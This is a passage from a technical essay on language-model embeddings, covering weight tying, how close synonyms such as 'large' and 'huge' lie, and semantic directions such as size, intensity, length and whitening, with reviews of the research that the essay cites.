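This bound doesn't show that interchangeable words must have nearby input embeddings, as they conclude, because it holds for any two words, including "large" and "flexible", even in an untrained model. The vector e_u is a row of X_ρ,u, so its length is at most the norm of that matrix, and the same goes for e_v. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, which here is at most twice the larger norm. Even two embeddings of length 1 that point in opposite directions, and so are a distance of 2 apart, satisfy the bound.

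The proof contains a much stronger statement that gets lost along the way. If the prediction is the same with either word, the vector at the gap must be the same too. Call the weighted average of the other embeddings in the text m. Adding *u* moves the result from m towards e_u by a positive fraction w_u of the distance, so

w_u (e_u − m) = w_v (e_v − m)

This puts e_u and e_v on the same ray from m. If they were different points, m would have to lie on the line through them in every text. The averages of real texts don't all lie on one line, so e_u and e_v must be equal. For this simple network, then, the conclusion is right, and stronger than the published one.

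The result doesn't carry over to a normal transformer, whose learned weights can treat two words alike even if their embeddings differ. Bertolotti and Cazzola suggest that it may still hold more widely, and point to research on when networks are invertible. An invertible network can't map two different embeddings to exactly the same output, but it can map distant embeddings to similar outputs. Since "large" and "huge" have only similar effects, invertibility wouldn't guarantee that their embeddings are close.

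### An experiment with artificial synonyms

Their experiment is better evidence than the input theorem, partly because it uses an ordinary transformer layer with learned weights. The model is given seven binary digits, one of them hidden, followed by a letter that marks whether the total number of ones is even or odd. It predicts the hidden digit, which it can do by counting the visible ones and checking the letter.

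To create synonyms, Bertolotti and Cazzola gave each digit two symbols. A 1 appears as 1A or 1B with equal probability, so they are interchangeable as inputs and outputs. A 0 appears as 0A one time in ten and as 0B nine times in ten. 0A and 0B mean the same thing as inputs, but 0B is more likely to fill a gap. The embeddings had four dimensions, and the researchers ran each version five times and tracked the distance between the two symbols for each digit.

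| | 1A and 1B | 0A and 0B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable as inputs | yes | yes |
| Interchangeable as outputs | yes | no |
| Untied model, input embeddings | move together | move together |
| Untied model, output embeddings | move together | stay apart |
| Tied model | move together, and faster | unstable distance |

The untied model came close to the best possible accuracy, which is about 70 percent because the choice between 1A and 1B is a coin toss. The tied model did slightly worse. When the researchers removed the 0 twins, the tied model did slightly better than the untied one. When they removed the 1 twins instead, the untied model did much better.

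The difference in accuracy disappeared in a larger transformer with two layers and 32 dimensions, probably because the extra parameters let the tied model work around the conflict. 0A and 0B still became close only in the untied model's input matrix. Two other kinds of network, an LSTM and an MLP-Mixer, gave similar results, but 0A and 0B took longer to become close.

A further test used real text, 5 GB of English sentences from books. Bertolotti and Cazzola gave each of 100 common tokens, such as "the" and "time", two entries in the vocabulary and chose between them at random at every occurrence. In a three-layer transformer with 128 dimensions, the vectors for a token's two entries moved together in both matrices, while the vectors for different words stayed apart.

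So training pulls the embeddings of interchangeable tokens together, even when nothing marks the tokens as related. But these twins, like the words in Wang's simulation, are perfect synonyms, so the experiment can't show how much of the pull remains for near-synonyms like "large" and "huge".

### Which models tie, and why

Tying makes small models much smaller. In Pythia-70M, which is untied, the input and output matrices hold 73 percent of all parameters, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). In Pythia-2.8B they hold only 9 percent, so tying would save proportionally less. Several developers therefore tie the matrices in their small models but not in their large ones.

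| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 1B, 3B | 8B, 70B |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 | |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | first OLMo-1B | second OLMo-1B, OLMo 2 and 3 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-Neo 2.7B | all Pythia models |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | all sizes | |
| DeepSeek | | V3 |

NVIDIA's documentation of its model-training software lists Gemma 4 as tied only, and a converted copy of the E4B version on Hugging Face has tying switched on. The newer Qwen3.5 series includes untied models, such as a 32-layer model whose configuration file on Hugging Face has tying switched off.

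Small models often predict better when tied, even though tying leaves them with fewer parameters. *Leviathan* (2026) compared models of about 400 million parameters. Untying the matrices increased the parameter count by 50 percent, but the loss on held-out text was slightly worse, at 2.801 nats against 2.784. *onóna* (2026) found that untying raised the loss by 0.009 nats at 142 million parameters. These small differences fit the idea that words that are alike as inputs are mostly alike as outputs, so sharing one matrix gives a small model useful information. Untying did help slightly in multilingual models in the style of BERT. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which it raised the average score on a set of language tasks from 62.3 to 62.7.

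The argument for sharing is clearer in word2vec. *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions* (2019) derives each word's context vector from its word vector instead of learning the two separately. This halves the number of parameters, and the resulting vectors did about as well on similarity and analogy tests. This makes sense because word2vec's window extends on both sides of a word, so if "large" is near "house", then "house" is near "large". A next-token model lacks this symmetry because what comes before "large" is different from what comes after it.

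If a tied model had no layers and all its embeddings had the same length, it would always predict the current token again, such as "large" after "large". It would score each possible next token by the dot product of that token's embedding with the current token's, and the current token would score highest. To predict a different token, the layers have to move the hidden state away from the current token's embedding.

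### What tying does to the matrix

Lopardo and colleagues tested whether a tied matrix is more similar to an untied model's input matrix or its output matrix. Their best comparison uses two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied, with the same core architecture but different versions of the training data. Since the coordinates of separate models don't correspond, they fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other, then measured the average cosine between the vectors for matching tokens. The tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix.

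They also counted how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours are the same in two matrices. This count requires no fitting and is closer to the question about "large" and "huge".

| Models | Tied matrix and untied output matrix | Tied matrix and untied input matrix | Untied input and output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (tied), OLMo-1B (untied) | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3 4B (tied), Qwen3 8B (untied) | 71% | 37% | 37% |
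| GPT-Neo 2.7B (tied), Pythia 2.8B (untied) | 41% | 37% | 61% |

In the OLMo and Qwen pairs, a token's neighbours in the tied matrix are mostly its neighbours in the untied model's output matrix. The EleutherAI pair shows this pattern only slightly, and Pythia's two matrices agree with each other more than either agrees with GPT-Neo's. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to larger differences between Pythia and GPT-Neo. They had only one training run for each setting, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

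The last column shows that one can't infer a token's neighbours in one matrix from those in the other. In Qwen3 8B, the two matrices share only 37 percent of a token's neighbours on average. Guha found that a token's input and output embeddings in untied models are mostly near-orthogonal. This isn't evidence about meaning, though, because the layers in between can map one set of directions to the other.

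The tied matrix seems to resemble an output matrix more than an input matrix because it gets larger gradients from the output layer. In the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, about 70 percent of the gradient on the shared matrix, measured by size, came from its role in the output layer. To test this explanation, Lopardo and colleagues retrained the model with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to an untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were in the expected direction but tiny for a fivefold increase, so other causes may contribute.

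The same imbalance appears in untied models, where it limits how similar synonyms' input embeddings can be. After 20,000 steps, the average row of the untied OLMo-1B's input matrix still had a cosine of 0.87 with its random starting value, compared with 0.56 for the output matrix. About 76 percent (0.87²) of such an input row's squared length lies along its own random direction, so two of these rows can have a cosine of at most about 0.24, even if everything they have learned is the same. For the output matrix, the maximum is about 0.69. These maximums rise with more training. At the end of Pythia-1B's training, the average cosines with the starting values were 0.32 for the input matrix and 0.21 for the output matrix, so the maximums were about 0.90 and 0.96.

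This helps explain why nearly all the models in Guha's class of high average cosines are tied. Guha found that tied matrices follow the pattern of output matrices, whose cosines are distributed differently from those of input matrices. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that tying lowered the average cosine in small OLMo models, but it measured output matrices, while Guha compared input matrices. Both results would follow if untied output embeddings had the highest average cosine, untied input embeddings the lowest, and tied embeddings something in between. The OLMo models have between 4 million and 75 million parameters, so they may not be a good guide to larger ones.

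### Do models of different sizes agree?

If the distance between "large" and "huge" reflects the language and not chance in one training run, it should be similar in related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* tested this in the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each family, the researchers drew 20,000 tokens at random, computed the cosine between every two of them in each model (about 200 million pairs), and correlated these cosines between models.

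The correlations were high across the sizes of GPT-2, and close to 1 between each Llama 3 model and the version Meta trained further to follow instructions. The untied Llama 3 models (8B, 70B and an 11B version that also handles images) had high correlations for the output embeddings and low ones for the input embeddings. The correlations for Gemma 2 were also low, for reasons the researchers don't know. All Gemma 2 models are tied, so tying can't be the whole explanation.

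The split is surprising because the output embeddings are the ones that agree, even though Steck and colleagues' objection about free scaling applies more fully to untied output embeddings than to input embeddings.

Input embeddings can encode the same similarities of meaning and still have a low correlation, because nearly all of the 200 million pairs are unrelated, and in a near-orthogonal matrix their cosines are mostly noise. Suppose that each token has 20 related tokens among the 20,000, and that two models with 4,096 dimensions both give every related pair a cosine of exactly 0.3. If the other cosines are random, the correlation between the models is only about 0.27, although exactly the same words are alike in both. A high correlation could come from something other than meaning, such as a shared tendency for rare tokens to cluster.

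The same study also has a measure that ignores unrelated pairs. It approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compares the weights between models. For most tokens the weights were very similar, including for the input embeddings of the untied Llama 3 models. So a token's closest neighbours are largely the same across these models, but its similarity to other tokens differs. However, the ten closest neighbours of a common word may be mostly its own variants, so the models could all place "Large" and "larger" close to "large" and still differ on "huge". *Kronecker Embeddings* found clusters based on spelling in both tied and untied models.

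### Some tokens have sensible neighbours and others don't

The researchers also looked at which tokens have neighbours that make sense. For a sample of tokens in GPT-2 medium, they took each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted how many principal components explain 95 percent of the variation among them. They call this count the token's intrinsic dimension. It is about 605 for a random vector, and a lower count means the neighbours vary along fewer directions.

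| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| But | 569 | BUT, Yet, However, nevertheless |
| police | 577 | Police, cops, Officers, NYPD |
| East | 596 | Eastern, West, Northeast, South |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| Z | 616 | zag, zipper, zona |
| conspiring | 619 | plotting, suspic, challeng, theless |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip, Sov |

Tokens that score below the random score tend to have neighbours with related meanings, while tokens above it tend to have neighbours that are alike in spelling or not alike at all. The pattern isn't strict. "Pharma" scores 613 but has neighbours such as "Drug" and "Doctors".

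Some of these neighbours are synonyms with very different spellings, like "police" and "cops" or "But" and "Yet", so a tied model's embedding can place different words close together when their meanings are similar. But "West" is also among the neighbours of "East", so we would expect to find "small" near "large". The sample contains no size adjectives to test this. It also can't show whether the similarity comes from reading or writing words, because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both.

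### Is the similarity borrowed from the output side?

Perhaps tied models have similar vectors for synonyms only because the output layer requires them. An untied model could then have dissimilar input vectors for " large" and " huge", and its layers could make their representations similar. The strong output gradients, the neighbour counts in OLMo and Qwen, and the low correlations among Llama 3's input embeddings all support this explanation.

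Alternatively, untied input embeddings may also encode similarity of meaning, but in a token's nearest neighbours and in small differences between cosines, which barely affect a correlation over millions of unrelated pairs. The weights on Llama 3's nearest neighbours fit this explanation, as do Pythia's input embeddings, which rank pairs of words by similarity almost as well as GloVe's vectors do.

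Pythia's input matrix reflects meaning even though it never served as an output matrix, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the similarity comes only from the output role. That role better explains the size of the cosines, and perhaps which words come first in a tied model's list of neighbours. Scoring all three matrices from the two OLMo-1B runs against the SimLex-999 ratings would test this directly. If the untied input matrix scored about as well as the tied one, tying would matter mainly for how large the cosine between " large" and " huge" is. If it scored much worse, a good part of the similarity in GPT-2's embeddings would come from the need to predict words, and we would have less reason to expect it in the input matrices of the largest open models.

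## Which aspects of meaning appear as directions among the embeddings?

Researchers have found directions in word vectors that roughly correspond to size, goodness and the strength of an adjective, and the embedding matrices of language models contain some of them too. The matrices also have directions for properties unrelated to meaning, such as how many letters a token has. Two embeddings can be very similar along one of these directions and differ along nearly all the others, so "large" and "huge" could strongly share a feature even if the cosine between them is modest.

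### A strong feature in a weak cosine

In the earlier example, a layer could treat two words alike despite their low cosine because they shared a "big size" direction. Even a smaller shared component can matter. If the rows for " large" and " huge" have length 1 and a component of 0.3 along a size direction, that direction adds only 0.09 (0.3²) to their cosine. But 0.3 is about 19 times the typical component of a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions.

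A size direction is informative only if it is derived from other words and the rows for " large" and " huge" then lie on the same side of it. Finding some direction along which the two rows agree is not enough, because almost any two vectors agree along some direction. For example, two perpendicular unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.71 with the direction halfway between them.

Most directions also have no obvious meaning. In GPT-2 large, which has 1,280 dimensions, the ten tokens closest to a randomly chosen direction usually have little in common. In one such group, " female" and " alt" had a cosine of 0.06 with each other. Perhaps one time in five, many of the ten share something, such as being verbs in the third person singular. If the embeddings were spread evenly, even the closest of 50,000 tokens would have a cosine of only about 0.12 with a random direction. If two tokens both reached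 0.12, that would add only about 0.014 to the cosine between them, so they could easily be unrelated.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent properties of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version is false because, for example, language models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and evidence for one feature is little evidence for another. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim that a feature is a direction is well defined only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. So even if a model has a size direction in its later layers, we need separate evidence for one in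 its input embeddings.

### Building a size direction

The usual way to find a direction for size is to subtract the vector for "small" from the vector for "large". Opposites tend to have similar vectors, and subtraction removes what they share. An invented example with three coordinates illustrates this.

| Word | Shared by all words | About size | Big (+) or small (−) | Dot product with "large" | Dot product with "large" minus "small" |
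|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| small | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −0.5 |
| ruler | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| whale | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| mouse | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The cosine between "large" and "small" is 0.78 here. Ranking the words by their dot product with "large" puts "ruler" and even "small" ahead of "whale". The difference vector between "large" and "small" is (0, 0, 1), and ranking the words by their dot product with that vector gives a sensible order.

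Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, built a size scale from GloVe vectors of 300 numbers. One end consists of "large", "big" and "huge", and the other of "small", "little" and "tiny". They subtracted each small word's vector from each big word's vector and averaged the nine differences, which is the same as subtracting the average of the small words from the average of the big words. Using several words makes the scale depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

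They then projected the vectors of nouns onto scales like this and compared the results with human ratings. The nouns came from nine categories, including animals, sports and cities, and the scales covered 17 features, including size, danger and wealth. Not every feature makes sense for every category, so they tested 52 combinations. For each one, 25 people rated the nouns on a slider from 0 to 100.

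The median correlation between the projections and the ratings was 0.47. The correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities. Projections onto the size scale matched the ratings well for animals and mythological creatures. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation fell to 0.06, as the invented example suggests it would. The method also worked with other word vectors, though less well with word2vec, where the median was 0.33.

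Their second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. On average, each of the nine lines in a scale had a cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.10 for lines from a different scale. But each line shares a word with four of the other eight, so the cosine would be 4/√88, or 0.43, even if the six words were unrelated and their vectors were perpendicular and equally long. Lines from different scales don't share words in this way, so 0.10 isn't the right baseline for 0.53. The agreement with human ratings is much better evidence that the scales are real.

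This scale can't independently test "large" and "huge", because both words help to define its upper end. One could easily rebuild it from "big", "enormous" and "gigantic" (if the tokeniser keeps them whole) and the three words for small sizes, and then check where " large" and " huge" fall.

### Twenty-eight scales in Gemma 3

GloVe isn't a language model, so its geometry may not carry over to one. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied the same idea to the embedding matrices of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They defined each direction with ten pairs of antonyms:

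d = (1/10) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the rows for the two words in an antonym pair, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful". Dividing each difference by its length gives every pair the same weight. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its row and d.

The human ratings came from an online survey of 1,750 people in the US, who rated 360 words on 40 scales such as kind–cruel, foolish–wise and soft–hard. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 words that the models don't store as single tokens, and 12 scales that were too similar to others, were too noisy or had too few antonym pairs. That left 301 words and 28 scales.

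For each scale, they correlated the words' positions in the embedding matrix with the average human ratings and found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7. These are high for such a crude method, given that the ratings are noisy and the model learned only to predict text. They used no layer of the network, so the information is in the matrix itself.

Gemma 3 uses the same embeddings for input and output, which leaves open whether these directions come from representing input words or from predicting output words. But Kozlowski and colleagues found similar patterns, with moderately weaker relationships, in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models they tested include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which have separate input and output embeddings. This supports the view that input embeddings encode meaning even when they aren't also used for output.

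The scales aren't independent. People who call something soft also tend to call it kind, and the projections show much the same associations. For each pair of scales, the researchers calculated how strongly the 301 words' positions on one scale correlate with their positions on the other, both in the survey and in Gemma 3 12B. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. The cosines between the directions also correlated with the associations in the survey, at 0.76. Many of these cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3.

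Psychologists have known since the 1950s that ratings on many scales mostly reduce to three underlying ones, which are evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the same structure in the principal components of the projections. In the embeddings, three components accounted for between 40 and 55 percent of the variance across the 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated, three components would account for about 11 percent, or around 17 percent after allowing for chance patterns among only 301 words.

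The first component was evaluation in the survey and in all three Gemma models. The third was roughly activity, with words like "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other. The second component separated "sword" and "army" from "lazy" and "soft" in the survey, but in Gemma it separated "spicy" and "fiery" from "plain" and "base", a contrast closer to vividness than to power.

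The 40 to 55 percent is a share of the variation in 28 projections that the researchers chose, not of the variation in the embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions and also encode grammar, topic, spelling and much else. The finding does suggest that "large" and "huge" could be close on several scales at once even if none of those scales contributes much to their overall cosine.

### Moving a word along a scale

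A direction can match human ratings without the model using it, so Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether changing the embeddings changed the model's answers. They asked the model which of two antonyms it associated more with a word, such as "winter", and had it complete a sentence giving the answer. They took the probabilities of the two antonyms as the next token and calculated the first antonym's share of the total. They averaged this share over the scale's ten antonym pairs and over both orders of the two antonyms.

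They then added a vector 0.35 times as long as the word's row, pointing along one of the 28 directions, to that row and rescaled the result to the row's original length. If the row was perpendicular to the direction, the new row has a cosine of 0.33 with the direction and 0.94 with the original row. The researchers chose this strength because the output stayed coherent and the word kept its meaning in preliminary tests.

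Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. Such side effects were larger when the two directions had a higher cosine similarity. In the 1B model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of scales. They were smaller but still clear in the 12B and 27B models.

Gemma 3 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so changing a word's row could affect both how the model processes the word as input and how likely it is to output it. But the test compares only the probabilities of the two antonyms, and the output embedding of "winter" doesn't affect their ratio. So the effect comes from the input embedding, which means that later layers use the directions in the embedding matrix.

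The side effects may have a simple geometric explanation. Adding 0.35d to a row of length 1 changes its component along another direction g by 0.35 times the cosine of d and g, or about 0.1 when the cosine is 0.3. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit another, in which later layers have learned that beautiful things tend to be kind and would produce the side effect even if the two directions were perpendicular. The two explanations predict nearly the same pattern because the cosines between directions track human associations. One could test between them by removing the vector's component along kind–cruel before adding it and checking whether the side effect remains.

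### Whitening, and the case for it

If training only partly determines the scale of each dimension, the cosine between two directions is as hard to interpret as the cosine between two words. To address this problem, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a different measure for output embeddings in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

They want the directions for two concepts to be at right angles if the concepts can vary independently. For example, one can change a word from English to French without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman, so the directions for language and gender should be perpendicular. They call a dot product with this property a causal inner product. It has the form xᵀMy for some matrix M, which they have to find without a list of every concept.

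Suppose there are as many freely varying concepts as dimensions, and the columns of G are their directions. If these directions are perpendicular and of length 1 under the new measure, then GᵀMG is the identity matrix, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Park and colleagues also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on another. Whether a word is French, for instance, is little help in guessing its gender. The covariance matrix of the output embeddings, which records how their coordinates vary together, is then

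Cov = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ

where D is diagonal and D⁻¹ holds the variance of each concept across the vocabulary. If every concept varies equally, D is the identity matrix and Cov equals GGᵀ, so M = Cov⁻¹. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D and use the identity for convenience.

Using this measure is equivalent to whitening the vectors, by multiplying each one by Cov^(−1/2), and then taking ordinary dot products.

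The strongest reason to whiten output embeddings is that it makes the cosine independent of arbitrary scaling. If one replaces every output embedding x by Ax, for any invertible matrix A, the covariance becomes A Cov Aᵀ, and

(Ax)ᵀ(A Cov Aᵀ)⁻¹(Ay) = xᵀ Cov⁻¹ y

In the earlier example, where tripling one coordinate raised a cosine from 0 to 0.8, the whitened cosine would stay the same. (One subtracts the average embedding first, since adding the same vector to every output embedding doesn't change the predictions either.)

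Park and colleagues tested their measure on the output embeddings of Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, such as small to big, each defined by pairs of words. They compared each pair's difference with the average difference of the other pairs for the same concept. These differences lined up much better than those between random words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. Most of the 27 directions were also nearly perpendicular to one another under the new measure, apart from related groups such as verb forms.

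The directions also affect predictions. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a vector for the gender concept to the final hidden state made "queen" the most likely. In similar prompts, adding the vector barely changed the relative probabilities of "king" and "King".

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions aren't evidence of anything the model has learned. It repeats the whitened analysis from a follow-up paper by Park's group, using different categories. Words for joy should have negative positions on a sadness axis, but after whitening they clustered around zero. Categories made of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same geometry, and so did a matrix of random numbers. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make every token's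 vector exactly perpendicular to every other, whatever the tokens meant. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but with thousands of dimensions the vectors are still close to perpendicular.

This is a convincing objection to using near-perpendicular directions as evidence. It is a weaker objection to the finding that word pairs for one concept line up, because Park and colleagues compared those pairs with random ones. Lee and colleagues add that Park and colleagues' theory covers only the vectors next to the output layer, so the proof doesn't extend to input embeddings or middle layers.

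Kozlowski and colleagues tested whitening on their 28 scales. It lowered the average correlation with the human ratings by about 20 percent, so a correlation of 0.5 would fall to about 0.4. They interpret this as evidence that the overlaps between directions are part of the meaning. People judge whether something is kind partly by whether it is soft, and whitening removes some of that shared variation.

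Another possible reason is that whitening stretches the directions in which embeddings vary least, some of which may be mostly noise. Removing only a few of the strongest components, as Mu and Viswanath did with older vectors, slightly improved agreement with people. Both explanations could be right. Either way, raw embeddings seem better for testing whether "large" and "huge" are alike in a way people would recognise, and whitened ones for comparing output matrices whose scaling may differ.

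### Length, spaces and first letters

Some of the clearest directions have nothing to do with meaning. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a blog post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, describes a direction for the number of characters in a token. Nanda fitted a linear regression from each embedding to the token's length and could recover the length very accurately. Each additional character corresponds to the same step along this direction. Overfitting is unlikely to account for the result, because a regression on 50,000 tokens with about 1,000 dimensions would explain only about 2 percent of the variance in a random target.

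The same method would be misleading for size. Only a few dozen adjectives describe size, and a regression with more dimensions than words can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Averaging the differences between antonyms' embeddings is safer because it fits no parameters.

There is also a strong direction for whether a token begins with a space. Models need this information to tell where words start and end. For comparison, Nanda tested a direction of meaning, the average difference between single-token countries and their capitals. It explained 18.6 percent of the variance for countries that weren't used to calculate it, against 0.25 percent for a random vector. If the share explained is a squared cosine, the cosine is about 0.43, so each country's difference from its capital is still mostly particular to that pair.

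The embeddings also encode spelling. In GPT-J, EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model, a linear classifier can read a token's first letter from its input embedding. Lee and colleagues mention a related result for Pythia-70M, where an unsupervised method found a feature for words that begin with "w".

It makes sense for a model to keep this information. A tokeniser hides the letters of a word, but a model needs them for rhyming and spelling. It also needs token lengths to line up a table, since the length of a line is the sum of its tokens' lengths.

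However, being able to read a property from the embeddings doesn't show that the model uses it in that form. A reader of Nanda's post tested the length direction in Pythia-70M, which can predict where a line break should go in text with lines of roughly equal width. Removing the direction from the embeddings, or adding more of it, had little or no effect on this ability. Nanda replied that in another model, changing the direction had mattered a lot for ending lines after 80 characters, and wondered whether there might be several length directions. If there are, the model could still use the others after one is removed. The same could be true of size, so if changing a single size direction had no effect, that wouldn't show that the model ignores size.

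These directions also affect the cosine between " large" and " huge". Both tokens begin with a space, which raises their cosine slightly, though it does the same for " large" and " flexible". The two words differ by one letter in length and begin with different letters, which lowers the cosine slightly. So some of the difference between the two rows is probably due to spelling, and would remain even if the words had the same meaning.

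### What does "huge" minus "large" encode?

Subtracting one antonym's embedding from the other's leaves a direction that represents the scale on which the two words differ. Subtracting the embedding of "large" from that of "huge" should cancel most of what the words share, including size, and leave whatever separates them. The most obvious candidate is intensity, since "huge" is the stronger word.

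Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for a general intensity direction. They subtracted the vector of a mild adjective from that of an extreme one on the same scale, as in "gorgeous" minus "pretty", and averaged such differences over many scales. An adjective with a higher cosine to this average should be more intense. They tested this on three sets of adjectives that people had ranked by intensity. One set contains the scale big, large, enormous, huge, gigantic, on which "huge" is two steps above "large". They calculated the direction from one set and tested it on another, leaving out of the calculation any scale whose mildest or most extreme word also appeared in the test set.

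The table gives the share of adjective pairs that each method put in the right order. One method ranks the rarer word as stronger. The BERT vectors come from sentences in which the researchers swapped the adjectives for one another, and the figures are for the best layer.

| Method | DeMelo (548 pairs) | Crowd (330 pairs) | Wilkinson (61 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency alone | 57.5% | 60.6% | 75.4% |
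| Intensity direction, word2vec | 63.3% | 65.7% | 80.3% |
| Intensity direction, BERT | 64.6% | 73.9% | 93.4% |

The word2vec row is the most relevant to input embeddings, because word2vec also uses one fixed vector per word. Word2vec slightly outperforms the frequency method in all three sets. In the Wilkinson set, which contains the size scale, it gets 49 pairs right and the frequency method gets 46. BERT does better, but its score is somewhat inflated because it is the best result across 12 layers and several sets of sentences.

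Using a direction built from a single pair of words, "awesome" minus "good", BERT scored between 65 and 66 percent on DeMelo, about as well as with a direction built from a whole dataset. Word2vec needed more pairs to reach its best results. So the difference between one mild and one extreme word contains something general about intensity, at least in BERT's hidden states.

In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) tested separately whether a model encodes which scale an adjective belongs to and how strong the adjective is. To test for scale, they represented each scale by the sum of the vectors for its weakest and strongest adjectives, then ranked the scales by their cosine with each adjective's vector. A score of 1 means that the right scale always came first. Fixed vectors from fastText, a successor to word2vec, scored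 0.84, 0.72 and 0.98 on the three sets, and the larger version of BERT scored 0.85, 0.81 and 1.00. The test favors words at either end of a scale, because their own vectors are part of the sum, but the fixed vectors grouped adjectives by scale about as well as BERT did on the first and third sets.

To rank adjectives by strength, Lin and colleagues used a variant of the intensity direction, with hidden states from inputs that listed all the adjectives on a scale in random order. FastText put 68.5 percent of the pairs in the Crowd set in the right order, and the best encoder 75.2 percent. On the Wilkinson set, FastText got 83.6 percent right and the best encoder 96.7 percent. The researchers also prompted GPT-4, whose embeddings are private, and it got 73.9 percent right on Crowd and 85.2 percent on Wilkinson. Fixed vectors seem better at placing "large" and "huge" on a common size scale than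 at ordering them on it.

Even a model that encodes intensity may not use it. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a version of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, treated adjectives of different strengths on the same scale as if they were synonyms.

Word frequency is the main difficulty in interpreting these results. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that the mildest adjective is more common than the most extreme one in 75 percent of their scales. An intensity direction averaged over those scales will therefore also point from common words to rare ones. Park and colleagues built a direction from frequent to infrequent words out of pairs of synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". But "terrible" is also stronger than "bad", so part of their frequency direction may be intensity.

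"Large" and "huge" differ in both frequency and intensity. To separate these, one could build a frequency direction from synonyms of about equal strength, such as "buy" and "purchase" or "begin" and "commence", and an intensity direction from the minority of scales where the extreme word is more common. After removing each direction's overlap with the other, one could project " huge" minus " large" onto both to see which contributes more to the difference.

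Both projections might well be small. If the two rows have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, their difference has length 1.18. Suppose the cosine between that difference and the intensity direction is 0.2, which would be more than 12 standard deviations above chance in 4,096 dimensions. Intensity would still account for only 4 percent of the difference's squared length. The rest would include frequency, spelling, the particular nouns each word goes with, and whatever remains of the rows' random initial values.

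## How can later layers bring synonyms together?

Later layers can compute the same property from two embeddings that have nothing in common. One neuron that responds to both words is enough. It adds the same vector to both hidden states, and the layers above it can then treat "large" and "huge" alike. Similar embeddings make this more efficient and probably quicker to learn.

### One neuron for two words

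Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which consists of thousands of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes the dot product of the hidden state with its input weights. If the result is positive, the neuron multiplies its output weights by that number and adds them to the hidden state, but if it is negative, the neuron adds almost nothing.

Suppose the embedding of "large" is (1, 0, 0) and that of "huge" is (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0. A neuron with input weights (1, 1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with each embedding, so it fires equally for both words. If its output weights are (0, 0, 3), the hidden states become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their dot product is now 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so the cosine is 0.9 and the angle between them has fallen from 90 degrees to about 26.

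Any later layer whose weights point along the third coordinate now gets the same input from both words. But the first two coordinates are still there, so a later layer can use them to tell "large" from "huge".

A later neuron could also detect both words through its own input weights, without this step. But then every neuron that depends on size would need weights for every size word, whereas the merging neuron combines the words once for all later layers.

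### What the neuron costs

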